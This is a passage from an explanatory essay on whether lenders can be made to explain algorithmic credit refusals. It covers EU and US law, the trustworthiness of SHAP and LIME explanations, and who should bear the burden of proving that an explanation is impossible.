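Steve's lender therefore couldn't satisfy this duty by printing out 42,000 pages of multiplications. A LIME summary that only approximates what the model did wouldn't satisfy it either, because the words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. The theorems about short explanations don't rule one out, because the customer asked how her own data was used, not about every possible applicant.

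The judgment also deals with companies that say they can't explain a decision when they mean they would rather keep the explanation secret. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically exclude the customer's right of access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

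The AI Act also requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit, to log events automatically. Vendors and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log could meet this requirement and still contain too little to rerun a decision. A lender that expects disputes should also keep each application and the exact version of the model used, which are usually enough to rerun the decision.

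These logging rules, and the transparency rules in Article 13, don't yet apply to credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and, the National Law Review reports, moved the start date for credit assessment and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of those standards.

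Article 86 gives people like Steve the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role ..." and of the main elements of the decision (wording reproduced in SpringLex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions in which a person made the final choice using an AI system's output.

The starting date of this right is debatable. The amended *Article 113* postpones only parts of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that Steve has no high-risk system to ask about until December 2027.

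### American law and the withdrawn guidance

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, lenders must give the principal reasons and can't just tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

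This duty matches the first of Doshi-Velez and Kortz's questions, about the main factors. The Court of Justice also pointed towards the second, about what would have changed the result. The difference matters for the Steve who had five warning flags and 9 points. A notice listing his default, high debts and low income would be accurate, and if he cleared all three he would have 2 points and get the loan. But he wouldn't learn from it that clearing only the first two would leave him with 4 points and another refusal.

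In a 2022 circular printed in the Federal Register, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees these rules, told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means they can't give specific and accurate reasons. It added that not understanding their own methods is no defence. The CFPB also warned that explanation software only approximates a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which "may not be possible" with less interpretable models.

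The CFPB thus accepted that some models might be impossible to explain, and concluded that lenders couldn't use them. This answer is sound, because even if nobody can explain one model, a lender can comply with the law by using another. In Rao's terms, the law restricts capabilities and still requires explanations to be understandable and accurate.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, along with a later circular against choosing reasons from a standard checklist when they weren't the real ones. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation that lenders can't plead complexity, but the circular was a statement of policy and created no duties of its own. The statute and the regulation still apply, and neither mentions an exception for complexity.

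### Explanations from someone who would rather not explain

A lender may be able to explain a refusal and still have reasons to explain it badly. In a 2023 talk that Jessica describes on a statistics blog, the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where both sides want an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, where the explainer's interests oppose the recipient's. A lender may not want to reveal the real grounds for a refusal, because applicants could then make the smallest change that gets them accepted.

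Von Luxburg argued that guarantees are of little value in adversarial settings. Tools such as SHAP and LIME can give very different explanations of the same decision, and a slight change to the model can alter the result. A lender can therefore try several tools and choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but hides what matters. On this view, laws that guarantee a right to explanation overlook this problem.

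Von Luxburg was doubtful even in cooperative settings. One extension of SHAP assigns scores to combinations of inputs as well as to single inputs, and it recovers the model exactly if it covers combinations as large as any the model uses. But a model with 100 inputs that combines up to five at a time could need more than 79 million scores, so the guarantee is useful mainly for models simple enough to understand without it.

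The adversarial argument is a good reason not to let the lender choose the explanation, but it doesn't show that a reliable explanation is impossible. If the lender says that Steve would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt, a court's expert can run the model to check. The lender might still choose a true statement that hides something, for example by reporting a sufficient set of flags that leaves out Steve's recent move. The remedy is to let Steve or the expert choose which changes to test. Human loan officers have the same motive to mislead, and an expert can't rerun their decisions to check their explanations.

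Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, oppose the growing movement to make explanations compulsory. They argue that the explanations current software produces, which they call "fool's gold", aren't unique, aren't sincere and come after the fact. People therefore can't rely on them, they say, to plan what to do next, to learn the actual reasons for a decision or to decide whether anyone deserves blame.

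This would be a strong case against the duty if LIME were the only way to comply. But both the Court of Justice and Regulation B require disclosure of the factors that the decision actually used, so a lender that sends a made-up reason has broken the rule. An explanation produced after the decision can also be true of it, as a test on the original model shows. The argument is stronger as a warning about enforcement, because if regulators accept whatever the software produces, applicants will get letters that only appear to give reasons and lenders will have no incentive to do better.

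Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, such as short decision trees, where they are suitable. They admit that these are sometimes less accurate, and want people to face that trade-off openly. Suppose a simpler model raises defaults from 3 per cent to 3.2 per cent on 10,000 loans, and each default costs the lender $10,000. The 20 extra defaults would cost $200,000, or $20 a loan, which many borrowers might accept in return for honest reasons. Few patients would accept a simpler model for reading medical scans if it missed 20 more cancers.

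### Who should have to prove what

In an ordinary American civil case, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz explain, the person complaining must produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side has to explain itself. But under credit law, every refused applicant is entitled to reasons without having to show that anything went wrong. A lender that says it can't give reasons is therefore asking for an exemption from an existing duty. The lender also has the model, the records and the vendor contract, while Steve has only a letter. For both reasons, the lender should have to prove that it can't comply, though what it has to prove depends on the grade of impossibility it claims.

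| The plea | What to ask the lender | What it should have to prove | What should follow if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical: no such explanation can exist | Does the law require the explanation that the theorem rules out? | A theorem that applies to this model and to what the law requires | Lawmakers change the duty for everyone |
| Physical: the information is gone | What did you keep, and who else has a copy? | That no copy survives, that nobody can recompute the information, and that it kept what it should have | Steve gets a new decision with proper records |
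| Computational: the search is too hard | Is this case hard, or only the worst case? | What it ran on Steve's case, for how long, and how far it got | Steve gets the best partial answer, with its limits stated |
| Practical: it costs too much | Who could do it, and at what price? | Quotes, failed attempts, and why a clearer model wouldn't do | A court or lawmakers decide who pays, or whether the stakes justify the cost |

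The burden on the lender is lighter than it may look. Only the claim that an explanation is logically impossible applies to every possible explainer, and a mathematical proof can settle it. For claims of physical, computational or practical limits, the lender mostly has to document its own situation and efforts.

When a lender pleads a practical limit, it should usually pay for the explanation itself, because it chose the model and can spread the cost. If the vendor charges $300 for an explanation and one refused applicant in 50 asks for one, the cost averages $6 per refusal. Doshi-Velez and Kortz warn that such costs weigh more on small companies. That may be a reason to make the vendor share them, but Steve should still get an answer.

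Once the lender has given an explanation, Steve should have to give some reason to doubt it before a court orders an investigation. He might show that a neighbour with the same income and larger debts got a loan. The lender should then have to rerun the model on both applications, since it can do so easily and he can't. If he has access to the model himself, a court can reasonably expect more evidence from him.

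If a court accepts that a decision can't be explained, Steve still needs some protection. Doshi-Velez and Kortz discuss statistical evidence, which could show whether a lender refuses one group more often than another, but not what happened in a single case. They also describe strict liability, under which an injured person can recover damages without anyone having to explain the decision that caused the harm. Manufacturers already have to pay for injuries from badly designed products, however they arrived at the design.

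Cases where a lender has lost its records need particular care, because the lender could otherwise benefit from destroying them. Courts can already draw inferences against a party that fails to produce information it should have been able to provide, and can in some cases hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping. If the lender deleted Steve's application a week after he complained, a judge could infer that the file would have helped him.
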